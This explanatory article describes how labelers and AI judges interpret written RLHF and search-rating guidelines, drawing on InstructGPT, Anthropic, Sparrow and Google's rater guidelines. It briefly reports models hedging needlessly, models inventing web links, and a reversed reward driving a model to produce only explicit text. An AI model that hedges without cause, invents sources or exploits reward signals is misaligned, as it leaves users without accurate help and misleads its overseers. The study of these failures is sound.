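# How human labelers interpreted written guidelines, and what changed when AI judges replaced them

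## How a written guideline becomes a training label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Paid workers called labelers compare or score the model's answers, using a written guideline that describes what makes an answer good or bad. Search companies had organised similar work for years, with workers called raters scoring search results against long guidelines. More recently, developers have given a growing share of the comparisons to AI judges, which are language models that do the labeler's job at a much lower cost, often using similar text.

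A guideline has no effect until somebody reads it and applies it to a case. The result is a label, which usually just marks the better of two answers. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, is a well-documented early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who compared answers to some 33,000 prompts.

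### One pair of answers, from text to behaviour

Suppose a guideline asks labelers to choose the more helpful answer and adds that a good answer "is honest about uncertainty". A user has asked whether milk can go in the freezer. Answer A says in two sentences that it can, but that the user should leave room in the bottle because milk expands, and shake it after thawing. Answer B takes four paragraphs to say that it depends on the milk, that opinions differ, and that the user may wish to check with the manufacturer. The line about uncertainty was meant to stop models from presenting guesses as facts, and nothing about freezing milk is in serious doubt, so the intended choice is A. But the labeler remembers the line, notices that only B expresses any uncertainty, and picks B.

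The company now stores the question, the two answers and the fact that B won. It uses many such records to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output a labeler would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If the scores start equal, the predicted probability that B wins is 0.5. Training minimises −log P for the winning answer, so this record pushes B's score up and A's down. The prediction is 0.73 when B's score is 1 higher than A's, and 0.88 when it is 2 higher.

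The training formula that Ouyang and colleagues give uses only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer from the data. It includes neither the guideline nor the labeler's reason, so anything the winning answer has more of, such as length, politeness or hedging, could explain why it won. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that most preference datasets record only which answer won, even when labelers worked from written principles, and that reward models then learn correlates of winning, such as length. They propose a reward model that takes the principle as an input, so that changing the text can change the scores. An AI judge also receives the guideline as an input, in its prompt at every comparison. But if a developer then trains another model only on the judge's choices, the guideline is no longer an input.

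In the last step, the language model produces answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. If there are enough records like the milk one, the model hedges about milk, and then about other things too. Something similar seems to have happened with InstructGPT. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit arose partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means being open about the limits of one's knowledge, but they did not test this with a different instruction.

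One labeler's interpretation of the guidelines can also affect more than one pair of answers. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Most comparisons had only one labeler, for cost reasons.

### Where the reader interprets

The labeler in the milk example made one visible decision, but it depended on several interpretations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) draws on legal theory to argue that ambiguity enters both when people write rules and when someone applies them, so careful drafting cannot remove all of it.

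Before applying any criterion, the labeler has to work out what the user wanted. Someone asking about milk may mean a carton from the shop or expressed breast milk, and the better answer may depend on which. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer the user's intent and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that labelers could infer the wrong intent because they did not write the prompts. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced about a fifth of the disagreements they examined in two datasets to prompts that can be read in more than one way. For example, when the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described itself as a database server and the other displayed a command prompt.

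Whoever applies the guideline must then decide what its words mean. He et al. use the rule "minimize harm", which might cover only physical injury or also emotional and reputational damage. Similarly, "honest about uncertainty" could mean admitting doubt where there is doubt, or sounding tentative.

Criteria can also conflict, so the labeler has to weigh them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate, and a labeler who has three principles for judging replies: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. Each is desirable, and how the labeler ranks them determines which reply is preferred. Buyl and colleagues sort pairs of replies by whether the principles favour the same reply, conflict, or favour neither. The principles settle the choice without the labeler's discretion only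 when they favour the same reply.

After weighing the guidelines, a labeler makes one choice between two responses, A and B. A labeler who finds A more accurate and B kinder, and narrowly chooses B, can leave the same record as one who thinks B is better in every way. Some projects also record the strength of a preference or collect several people's labels for one pair, but this detail can still be lost in training. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted a winner about as decisively when labelers had disagreed as when they had agreed.

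### What counts as an interpretive failure

An interpretive failure is a label that departs from what the guideline's writers meant because of how the labeler read or applied the text. The milk label is an example. If the labeler had decided on A and clicked B by accident, the label would be just as wrong, but it would be a slip. Labelers usually correct a slip when they look again, but a labeler who has misread the guideline will choose B again and defend it.

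Other unwelcome labels involve no misreading. If the guideline had said "always prefer the answer with more caveats", B would have been the faithful choice and the fault would lie with the people who wrote the guideline. If both answers were short and correct, but one was a list and the other a paragraph, two labelers could disagree without either misreading the guideline. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to individual taste rather than error, and found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements they studied.

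Existing classifications only partly match these distinctions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that comes from labelers' own beliefs, which it treats as worth studying, from "noise", which includes both lapses of attention and unclear guidelines. These two kinds of noise affect training differently, because lapses of attention cause scattered errors while an unclear sentence can lead many labelers to the same answer. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which covers the labeling of toxic comments, separates unclear task descriptions from true randomness, and also lists differences between raters and problems in the comment itself as distinct causes.

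Labels alone rarely show which kind of error produced them. Buyl and colleagues counted how often human labels in two safety datasets went against an answer that every applicable principle favoured. The rates for general preferences were 29% in one dataset and 14% in the other. But neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers borrowed 21 from a public consultation and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply them. Their figures therefore include misreadings, slips, GPT-4o's own errors, and departures from principles that the labelers may never have had. The cause of the hedging in InstructGPT is similarly uncertain. The labelers may have applied a sensible instruction too broadly or followed a badly drafted one exactly, and the record of which answer won doesn't include their reasons.

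### Why more labels do not cure a shared misreading

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect more of them. Suppose each labeler independently has a 70% chance of choosing the label the guideline's writers would choose. A majority of five labelers is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. This is the reasoning behind jury theorems, which are mathematical results about group decisions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) note in *Jury Theorems* that the optimistic conclusion holds only in suitable circumstances.

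A misleading sentence in a guideline takes those circumstances away. Suppose the line about uncertainty misleads most of the pool, so that on pairs like the milk one each labeler has only a 0.3 chance of choosing the answer the guideline's writers would choose. A majority vote is then right 16% of the time with five labelers and 8% with eleven, so the extra labels make the result worse. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that some shared circumstance has pushed the whole group below even odds. If one pair in five triggers the misreading and labelers have better than even odds on the rest, the error rate settles at 20%, however many more labelers the company hires.

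Milder forms of shared error still reduce how much information each extra vote adds. If the correlation between voters is γ, n votes are about as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are about as informative as ten independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, which by the same formula makes them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges.

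Pooling happens inside the reward model too, even when each pair has only one label, because the model fits a single scoring rule to thousands of similar pairs. Random clicks partly cancel out and mostly shrink the gaps between scores, while a steady preference for hedging accumulates. The mathematics of reward modelling allows for random choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes one version that assumes labelers choose completely at random 10% of the time. This allowance will not correct the labels of a pool that has misread a sentence in the guidelines, because those errors are not random.

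### What agreement measures

Teams often check their labels by giving the same items to two people. The agreement rate is the share of items on which both give the same label. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labelers agree on 73 of 100 pairs, roughly the rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported, and each chooses A half the time. By chance, they would both choose A on 25% of pairs and B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If both labelers instead chose the same label 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same 73% agreement would yield a kappa of 0.16.

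Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, split 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed 73.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two labelers) of 0.20. The group asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and given only a short definition did no better, at 72.5% and 0.15. The group given detailed guidelines reached 93.7% and 0.78. Detailed text can therefore bring readers close to a common reading, at least on a yes-or-no question.

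Labelers can share a reading that the guideline's author didn't intend. Two labelers who both take "honest about uncertainty" to mean "sounds tentative" will agree on every pair like the milk example, and their kappa on those pairs could be 1. To catch them, a team needs gold labels, which it treats as correct, usually because the guideline's author supplied them. The gap between researchers and labelers can be large. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early OpenAI project in which researchers matched one another on about 60% of four-way choices but matched their labelers on only 38% or 46%, depending on the task.

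### Whose judgment the label stands for

Gold labels presuppose that the authors' view is the right standard. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether it is depends on the labelers' role, and distinguishes three possible roles. Under *extension*, labelers answer as the system's designers would if they had the time. Under *evidence*, labelers supply information the designers lack, either about a fact or about what some community believes. Under *authority*, labelers have standing to decide as a representative group of the public, somewhat like a small legislature.

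If labelers are asked whether a joke is offensive, each role treats disagreement with the designers differently. Under extension, a labeler who departs from the designers' view has made an error, and the designers may overrule the label without further argument. Under evidence about community standards, the labeler is wrong only if the community would see the joke differently, and the disagreement may correct the designers' view. Under authority, the group's verdict helps settle how the system should behave, even if the designers disagree, provided it remains a reasonable view of what "offensive" means. The roles also call for different checks. Coyne holds that designers' gold labels suit extension, and that high agreement is the wrong goal where labelers represent a varied public.

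InstructGPT looks like a case of extension, and Coyne classifies it that way, with a reservation. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", since they wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions about hard cases. In the same discussion, they said the model had also learned the labelers' own preferences. OpenAI also asked people applying to be labelers how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which makes more sense if labelers are a source of evidence.

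Coyne objects that instructions seldom specify the intended role. A labeler told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, a personal sense of those words or the standards of a community. Labelers will settle this differently, and the reward model will learn from the mixture. Coyne suggests this may partly explain the low agreement many projects report. This is a conjecture, but the hate speech experiment offers some support. People given only a short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as people giving their personal views, as if they too had relied on personal views.

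If Coyne is right, some labels look like interpretive failures only because the guideline writers never decided whose judgment they wanted. Using an AI judge does not settle that question. Coyne sees a mixture of roles in Constitutional AI, a method in which a model applies written principles to its own or another model's answers. In Coyne's view, the designers' choice of principles is extension, while the model's interpretation of the words comes from the large body of text it was trained on.

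## What early RLHF labelers were told

Labeling instructions rarely specified whose judgment the developers wanted, but they settled many smaller questions through their choice of definitions and examples and the order of their criteria. OpenAI published its instructions, or long excerpts from them, in four papers between 2019 and 2022. Anthropic and DeepMind published theirs in 2022.

The published instructions record only one point in time. Ouyang and colleagues kept revising InstructGPT's instructions during the project, partly because some passages were confusing or inconsistent. Labelers also learned from sample judgments, feedback and conversations with researchers, any of which could change how they interpreted the written guidance.

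### A few lines and about a hundred examples

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on two tasks that involved continuing a passage of fiction in a given style and two that involved summarising Reddit posts or news articles. For each input, labelers chose the best of four outputs.

The instructions for Reddit summaries are about 60 words long. A good summary is "useful and a good summary in general", states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own. A bad one includes information that is not in the post. For news articles, the researchers added that a summary is bad if it contains quotations that do not appear word for word in the article.

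The first criterion is circular, and the others are not ranked. If one summary covers every important point but invents a small detail, and another invents nothing but omits a point, a labeler can't tell from the instructions which to choose. Ziegler and colleagues recognized the problem and had trouble labeling consistently themselves, because they often had to decide which of several flawed summaries had the least serious flaw. They suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it, which could help because two people who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are real.

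Labelers had to learn the rest from about 100 example comparisons provided by the researchers. It is hard to tell now what they learned from the examples and what they learned from the text. The researchers wrote that they had told labelers to penalise redundancy, but none of the four printed instructions mentions it, so labelers may have learned this from the examples. The instructions did not mention copying either, and the summarisation models copied whole sentences.

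The style tasks had narrower instructions. In one, labelers chose the most "vividly descriptive" continuation, judging both the quantity and the vividness of physical details. They had no rule for choosing between a passage with more details and one with more vivid details. In the other, they chose the most "positive and happy" continuation, but had to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

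That last line had an unintended effect when a programming error reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep. Training then favoured whatever labelers had rated worst, and the model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocuous. Labelers had evidently applied this part of the guideline consistently enough for the reward model to learn it well.

### Ranked criteria and scoring rubrics

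In the 2019 study, what labelers evaluated did not match the quality the researchers wanted. A largely overlapping team at OpenAI tried to fix this the following year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers, discussed their disagreements, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. They defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", which puts the labelers in the role Coyne calls extension.

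The instructions for comparing Reddit summaries list six dimensions, each with a short explanatory question. The dimensions are essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Those listed earlier generally count for more, so clarity usually outranks accuracy. But the researchers added that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one dimension against another, and that labelers would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

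One difficult comparison from the study illustrates how much this left open. A Reddit user was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The user's mother had left years before, and the user was afraid of crying and offending the future mother-in-law, who was coming along. The user was also having problems with the bridal party. Summary A mentioned doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party could get things done. Summary B mentioned only the fear of crying and giving offence. The researchers considered A inaccurate, because the user never expressed doubts about trying on dresses, and B accurate but missing the essence of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

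The order of the list favours A, since essence comes first. But a labeler who moved between comparing summaries and scoring them had to use "accuracy" in two ways. In the comparison instructions, accuracy means that the summary contains "the same information as the longer post", so B's omissions count against its accuracy too. In the separate scoring instructions, accuracy means only that the facts in the summary match the post, and omissions belong under "coverage".

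The scoring instructions were more detailed. Labelers gave each summary 1 to 7 points for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with descriptions of what deserved a 1, a 4 and a 7. They also had sample summaries with the researchers' own scores and explanations. A summary with any statement that was missing from the post or contradicted it, "no matter how small", could score at most 5 for accuracy. A 7 required no incorrect statements and no misleading implications. This left the meaning of a 6 unclear, though it was presumably for a summary with no false statement but a slightly misleading implication. The instructions referred confused labelers to a list of frequently asked questions, which the team had compiled from the first labelers' queries.

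For news articles, the researchers kept the same instructions but asked labelers to care less about whether a summary matched the article's purpose and whether its sentences were fluid. The human-written summaries in that dataset had started out as bullet points, so a labeler who faithfully applied the unmodified Reddit instructions would have marked down summaries for a format the researchers did not mind.

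Labelers agreed with the researchers much more often than in 2019. They chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The 2019 labelers had four options instead of two, which made chance agreement less likely, but kappa, which corrects for chance, still rose from at most 0.28 on Reddit summaries to 0.54. The longer instructions can't explain all of the improvement, because in 2020 the team also trained labelers with immediate feedback, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

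### Book summaries and the length budget

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had a model summarise short passages of a book, then summarise groups of those summaries, until it had summarised the whole book. They gave labelers three main criteria. Coverage meant including what was important and leaving out what was not, accuracy meant being faithful to the passage, and coherence meant making sense to someone who had not read it.

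At the upper levels, the "passage" was a set of machine-written summaries, and the researchers asked labelers to judge only against this text. If a lower-level summary had confused two characters, a higher-level summary that repeated the confusion counted as accurate, but one that used knowledge of the book to correct it did not. The researchers would have preferred to let labelers consult the original, but the models could not process that much text at once.

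A fourth criterion, abstraction, rewarded summaries that described larger themes instead of listing events. It applied mainly at the upper levels, and labelers decided for themselves how much it mattered. The smaller rules left them much less to decide. For example, summaries should preferably be in the present tense, and a line break should mark a change of scene.

The instructions on length addressed a problem from the previous project, in which longer summaries had tended to do better. Wu and colleagues asked labelers to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length. If one summary ran to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another to 200, labelers were to prefer the one that used its budget better. They then found that length had an insignificant effect on quality. They did not test a group without this instruction, so it may not be the only reason.

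### InstructGPT's three definitions

Labelers who compared summaries knew what the task was, but InstructGPT's users could type anything, so OpenAI needed criteria that would apply to a poem, a legal question or a piece of code. The published excerpt from its instructions is about 740 words long, roughly twelve times the length of the 2019 instruction text for Reddit summaries.

The instructions define three terms:

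- A *helpful* output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. The examples include clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. "Football" should not automatically mean American football.
- A *truthful* output contains accurate information and does not mislead. In a summary, it does not add details that were missing from the input.
- A *harmless* output does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. Bad real-world advice counts as harmful.

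For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness come before helpfulness. Labelers should make an exception when one output is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task does not seem to be in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice or loan applications. If two outputs are about equally helpful but have different faults, labelers should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an end user, or mark a tie if they cannot tell. In borderline cases, they should ask which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you with this task". The excerpt ends with a note that these decisions can be hard and a request that labelers use their best judgment.

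Labelers first work out what a user wanted and what OpenAI meant by its definitions, but in borderline cases, under the customer assistant test, they consult their own preferences instead. A labeler who likes brisk service and one who likes reassurance can therefore both follow the test correctly and choose different outputs.

The excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluations and contains no line about epistemic humility, although Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such an instruction had made InstructGPT hedge. One example discourages hedging. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should refute the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear". Labelers who produced the training data had different instructions, which put helpfulness first and may have included the line about humility.

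OpenAI wrote separate instructions for a test of toxic language, which it defined as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text". Labelers scored each output 0, 1 or 2 for toxicity. A score of 1 meant that the text was slightly toxic or that some people could consider it toxic, which are different judgments. One labeler might give a 1 to a remark that everyone would find mildly rude, while another might give a 1 to a remark that they found harmless but that would anger a particular group.

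### One sentence, two opposite labels

OpenAI's instructions include, as an example of helpful behaviour, "Not assuming extraneous extra context outside of what's given", apart from facts about the world, "unless that's an implied part of the task". OpenAI explains that if a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the output should not make up an excuse about being busy until next weekend, but it may invent a context if the user asks for an email to Socrates.

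Suppose a user types "Write a cover letter for a nursing job" and gives no other details. Output A is a finished letter from an applicant with six years' experience on a cardiac ward. Output B has the same structure but leaves blanks for the applicant's experience and qualifications.

One labeler prefers B. The user never mentioned a cardiac ward, so this labeler sees the six years as an invention about a real person's life, like the excuse in the email. Another prefers A because a cover letter has to describe some experience. The user gave none, so this labeler sees making some up as an implied part of the task, as it is with Socrates. Both readings are reasonable, and each labeler can cite an example from the same bullet point.

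The customer assistant test does not decide between A and B. Someone who wants a model letter to learn from might prefer A, while someone who plans to send the letter tonight might prefer B. Unless OpenAI had a view about such cases, a labeler could choose either one without misinterpreting the guidelines.

### Anthropic's open definitions

InstructGPT's instructions gave labelers definitions but also relied on their judgment. Two other projects from 2022 are often easier to understand as attempts to rely more heavily on either definitions or judgment.

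*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's approach. Crowdworkers hired through online platforms chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what these words meant. They thought human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They also hoped that data from a varied crowd would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

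The crowdworkers still received a fair amount of guidance. Basic instructions appeared when the interface loaded, and the helpfulness task linked to a longer page. There Anthropic compared a good assistant to a friend or an expert, and warned about invented facts, irrelevant chatter and claims to have looked something up. It also commented on sample replies to a user who asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. It called a reply with an exact price "terrible", because the model cannot know it, and preferred a reply that admits this but guesses a few hundred dollars to one that just declines to help. The preferred reply bases its guess on a distance of about two thousand miles, more than twice the real one, and Anthropic did not comment on the error.

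The longer page also contained a warning to view any web link "with great suspicion", because the model often made them up. Yet crowdworkers often preferred replies with links that did not work. Bai and colleagues had not expected them to do much fact-checking, even though it was part of the page's instructions. Workers had to follow a link to read the warning, which may partly explain their preference.

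Partway through the project, Anthropic sent further suggestions over Slack to a smaller group of regular workers. For the harmfulness task, one suggestion was to ask for important information and "view factual inaccuracy as harmful (or just view confident inaccuracy as harmful)". A wrong answer about a drug dose that the model presents as uncertain is harmful under the broader wording but may not be under the one in parentheses. Workers outside the Slack group may not have counted inaccuracy as harm at all.

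Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of choices, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with OpenAI's results. The conversations could be about anything and the researchers did not select workers for agreement, so the open definitions were not necessarily the cause. The researchers were also less concerned about disagreement than OpenAI's summarisation team, because they wanted varied data and were not trying to reproduce their own judgments.

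### Sparrow's 23 rules

Google's DeepMind took the opposite approach with Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions with supporting evidence from the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started with three broad goals, that Sparrow be helpful, correct and harmless. They adapted these from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), replacing "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They then divided the goals into 23 rules because umbrella terms such as "toxicity" can be ambiguous.

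Twelve of Sparrow's rules concern harm, seven concern correctness and four concern helpfulness. The shortest have seven words, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." The longest, on medical advice, has 33. Some rules include an exception. For example, Sparrow must not offer financial advice but may answer general questions about investment. Other rules cover behaviour that raters might not otherwise penalise, such as claiming to have a body or to have sent an email. The researchers drew on existing classifications of harmful language and consulted a lawyer about the rules on legal, medical and financial advice.

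In the main rule task, a rater saw one rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it. The rater then judged whether Sparrow had broken it, on a five-step scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded the "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to yes or no. Because raters got a different rule for each conversation, every rule had to be short and make sense without the others. Before they started, raters practised on five to ten examples and saw the correct answers with explanations.

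Each of these judgments is about a particular rule, whereas a preference comparison records only which answer the labeler preferred. The reward model takes the wording of the rule and the conversation as input and predicts whether Sparrow followed the rule.

Raters still had to interpret the rules after the goals were split. One rule forbids microaggressions, defined as statements that "in subtle ways communicate some sort of bias" against historically marginalised groups. Agreement among raters was low on this rule and middling on a deliberately general one against statements that "could be considered harmful". A narrow rule can therefore be harder to apply consistently than a broad one if it contains a subtle concept. Glaese and colleagues thought better instructions or training might help.

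Alongside the rules, DeepMind gave raters a separate task in which they picked the reply they thought was best, and it used these choices to measure helpfulness. In one evaluation with three options, raters agreed 67% of the time after the researchers excluded ties. The two companies' methods therefore overlapped more than the contrast between intuition and rules suggests, since Anthropic's crowdworkers had worked examples and DeepMind's raters used their own idea of a good reply.

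### Later guidelines

Some guidelines written outside OpenAI drew on InstructGPT's text. One, in Lambert (2023), *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, covers chatbot comparisons and is partly derived from that text, but is much shorter, at about 250 words. Labelers used a slider from 1 to 8 to mark which of two responses was more helpful. The guideline defines "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful", whereas InstructGPT defined it as following the user's intention. The new definition extends the customer assistant test from borderline cases to every comparison. It also makes it much harder for a labeler to be wrong, since the guideline's author cannot easily overrule what someone personally finds useful. The guideline no longer lists truthfulness and harmlessness as separate criteria.

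Other wording from labelers' instructions was reused in prompts for AI judges. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a summarisation prompt adapted from Stiennon and colleagues. Its harmlessness prompt instructs the model to consider the response carefully and use its "overall judgement", which is almost exactly what Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to do.

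OpenAI reorganised its guidance around types of request. *How should AI systems behave*, published in early 2023, explains the company's work with ChatGPT's labelers, whom it called reviewers. OpenAI could not predict everything that users would type, so it gave reviewers a few categories and relied on the model to generalise from their ratings. Some guidance was specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content. OpenAI also released part of the guidelines as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which covers tricky topics, inappropriate requests and "culture war" subjects. A reviewer would first have to decide what kind of request had come in. For instance, the guidance for a question about a school's history curriculum could depend on whether the reviewer treated it as an ordinary question or a "culture war" topic.

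Fewer labeling instructions from after 2023 are public. The closest equivalent from a large developer is the Model Spec, a document about how OpenAI's models should behave, which the company announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). According to techyes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*, the expanded version of February 2025 had 63 pages, up from about 10. By comparison, the InstructGPT excerpt fits on one page.

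Unlike a labeling guideline, the Model Spec also has a public purpose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". It is unclear how much of it labelers see. The first draft, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), explained that parts of it came from earlier labeling documents. OpenAI intended researchers and labelers to use the Spec as a guideline for RLHF but had not yet used it that way. It was also developing techniques for models to learn from the Spec directly. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated that the company was training its models to align with the document's principles, and that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect them.

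## What search-quality raters are told

The September 2025 edition of Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) for search raters is 182 pages long, almost three times the length of OpenAI's Model Spec. People outside the company usually call it the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. About 16,000 contract raters work from it, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026).

Raters give two main kinds of rating. For Page Quality, they judge how well a web page achieves its purpose, without considering what anyone searched for. For Needs Met, they judge how helpful a search result is to people who typed a particular query. The two ratings can differ widely. In one of Google's examples, someone searches for "how many octaves on a guitar" and gets a box with the number of octaves on a piano, linked to a good page about pianos. Raters should give the page a medium to high Page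 Quality rating but give the result the lowest Needs Met rating, because it doesn't answer the question.

### Page Quality

The Page Quality scale has five points (Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest), with half-steps between them. Raters assess each page in a fixed order. They first identify its purpose, and rate it Lowest if it exists to harm or deceive people. They then check whether it is harmful, untrustworthy or spammy, and rate it Lowest if it is. Finally, they consider how well the page achieves its purpose.

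Harm comes first, so nothing else can make up for it. Google gives the example of a personal post about someone's experience of voting, which can earn a Highest rating. If the post gives the wrong date or place for voting, even through carelessness, raters should give it Lowest because readers could miss the election. InstructGPT's labelers had more freedom to trade off truthfulness against helpfulness.

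For pages that pass these checks, raters consider the effort, originality and skill behind the main content, and its accuracy if the page is informational. They must also research the site's reputation on every task, for example by searching for IBM while excluding IBM's own pages. If a site's description of itself conflicts with reputable independent sources, raters should believe those sources.

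Google groups several of these considerations under the abbreviation E-E-A-T:

- *Experience* is first-hand knowledge, such as having used the product under review.
- *Expertise* is knowledge or skill, such as an electrician's when the topic is rewiring a house.
- *Authoritativeness* means being a go-to source, as the government's passport page is for renewing a passport.
- *Trust* is the extent to which a page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

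Google tells raters that trust is the most important part of E-E-A-T (experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust) and that the other three help them assess it. Its example is a financial scam, which has low E-E-A-T even if the scammer is very experienced and expert and everyone considers them the best in the business.

### Topics that can harm people

Google sets higher standards for "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, which could significantly affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly qualify, and music award winners do not. The weather forecast is somewhere in between, because a slightly wrong forecast is usually harmless. Raters who are unsure can ask whether a careful person would look for an expert to avoid harm, or whether most people would be happy to ask a friend.

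A Your Money or Your Life (YMYL) page doesn't always need an expert author. Google distinguishes pages that share experience from pages that give information or advice. People with liver cancer can write a trustworthy forum discussion about coping with treatment, but information about life expectancy under different treatments should come from experts.

This distinction is difficult to apply, even to Google's own examples. Google gives its Highest rating to a question-and-answer page about how long most cancer patients live, where people describe how long a relative survived, because the page focuses on experience and not on medical advice. But a rater could easily read the survival times as information about life expectancy, and could then use the same guidelines to justify a much lower rating.

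Google also tells raters not to struggle over a Page Quality rating. If they are torn between two ratings, they should choose the lower, and if they are torn between three, the middle one. Two raters torn between the same ratings will therefore agree, even though neither knows any more about the page. Choosing the lower of two ratings also pushes doubtful pages down the scale, but Google chose that rule, and raters who follow it are not misreading the guidelines.

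### The meanings of a query

Needs Met also has five main ratings:

- *Fully Meets* is only for queries where almost everyone wants one specific result, and only for that result.
- *Highly Meets* is for a very helpful result.
- *Moderately Meets* is for a helpful result.
- *Slightly Meets* is for a less helpful result, or for one that is helpful only under an unlikely meaning of the query.
- *Fails to Meet* is for a result that is no use to all or almost all users.

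To use the scale, raters must work out what the query could mean. The *dominant* interpretation is what most users mean, though some queries don't have one. A *common* interpretation is what "many or some" users mean. *Minor* interpretations are those that fewer users have in mind, and Google divides them into reasonable and unlikely ones. A "no chance" interpretation is one that almost nobody intends.

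The query "hot dog" illustrates the bottom of the scale. Most people who search for it want recipes or nutritional information. A good page about *Hot Dog*, an obscure film from 1984, gets Slightly Meets because the film is an unlikely minor interpretation. Google calls an overheated pet a "no chance" interpretation, so a page about one would get Fails to Meet even if its advice were sound.

### Rating four results for "mercury"

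Google lists several meanings of "mercury" for English-speaking users in the United States but doesn't rate any results for that query. Suppose a rater has four accurate, well-made results: a page about the planet, one about the chemical element, the homepage of an insurance company called Mercury, and an article about a British aircraft designed during the Second World War.

Raters start with the query. They may look it up on Google, but they must not rely on the top results, which may omit some of its meanings. Google's list for the query "mercury" has no dominant interpretation. The planet and the element are common interpretations, the insurance company is a reasonable minor one, and the aircraft is an unlikely minor one.

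Google uses the query "ada" to show when no result can be rated Fully Meets. The query could refer to the Americans with Disabilities Act, the American Dental Association or the American Diabetes Association. Each has an official homepage, but none of these homepages can get Fully Meets because most users aren't looking for the same one.

The rater then considers each result under the meaning of the query that it matches. The pages about the planet and the element can both get Highly Meets. So can the insurance company's homepage, even though fewer people want it, because Google allows this rating for any reasonable interpretation. The article about the aircraft can get at most Slightly Meets, no matter how good it is.

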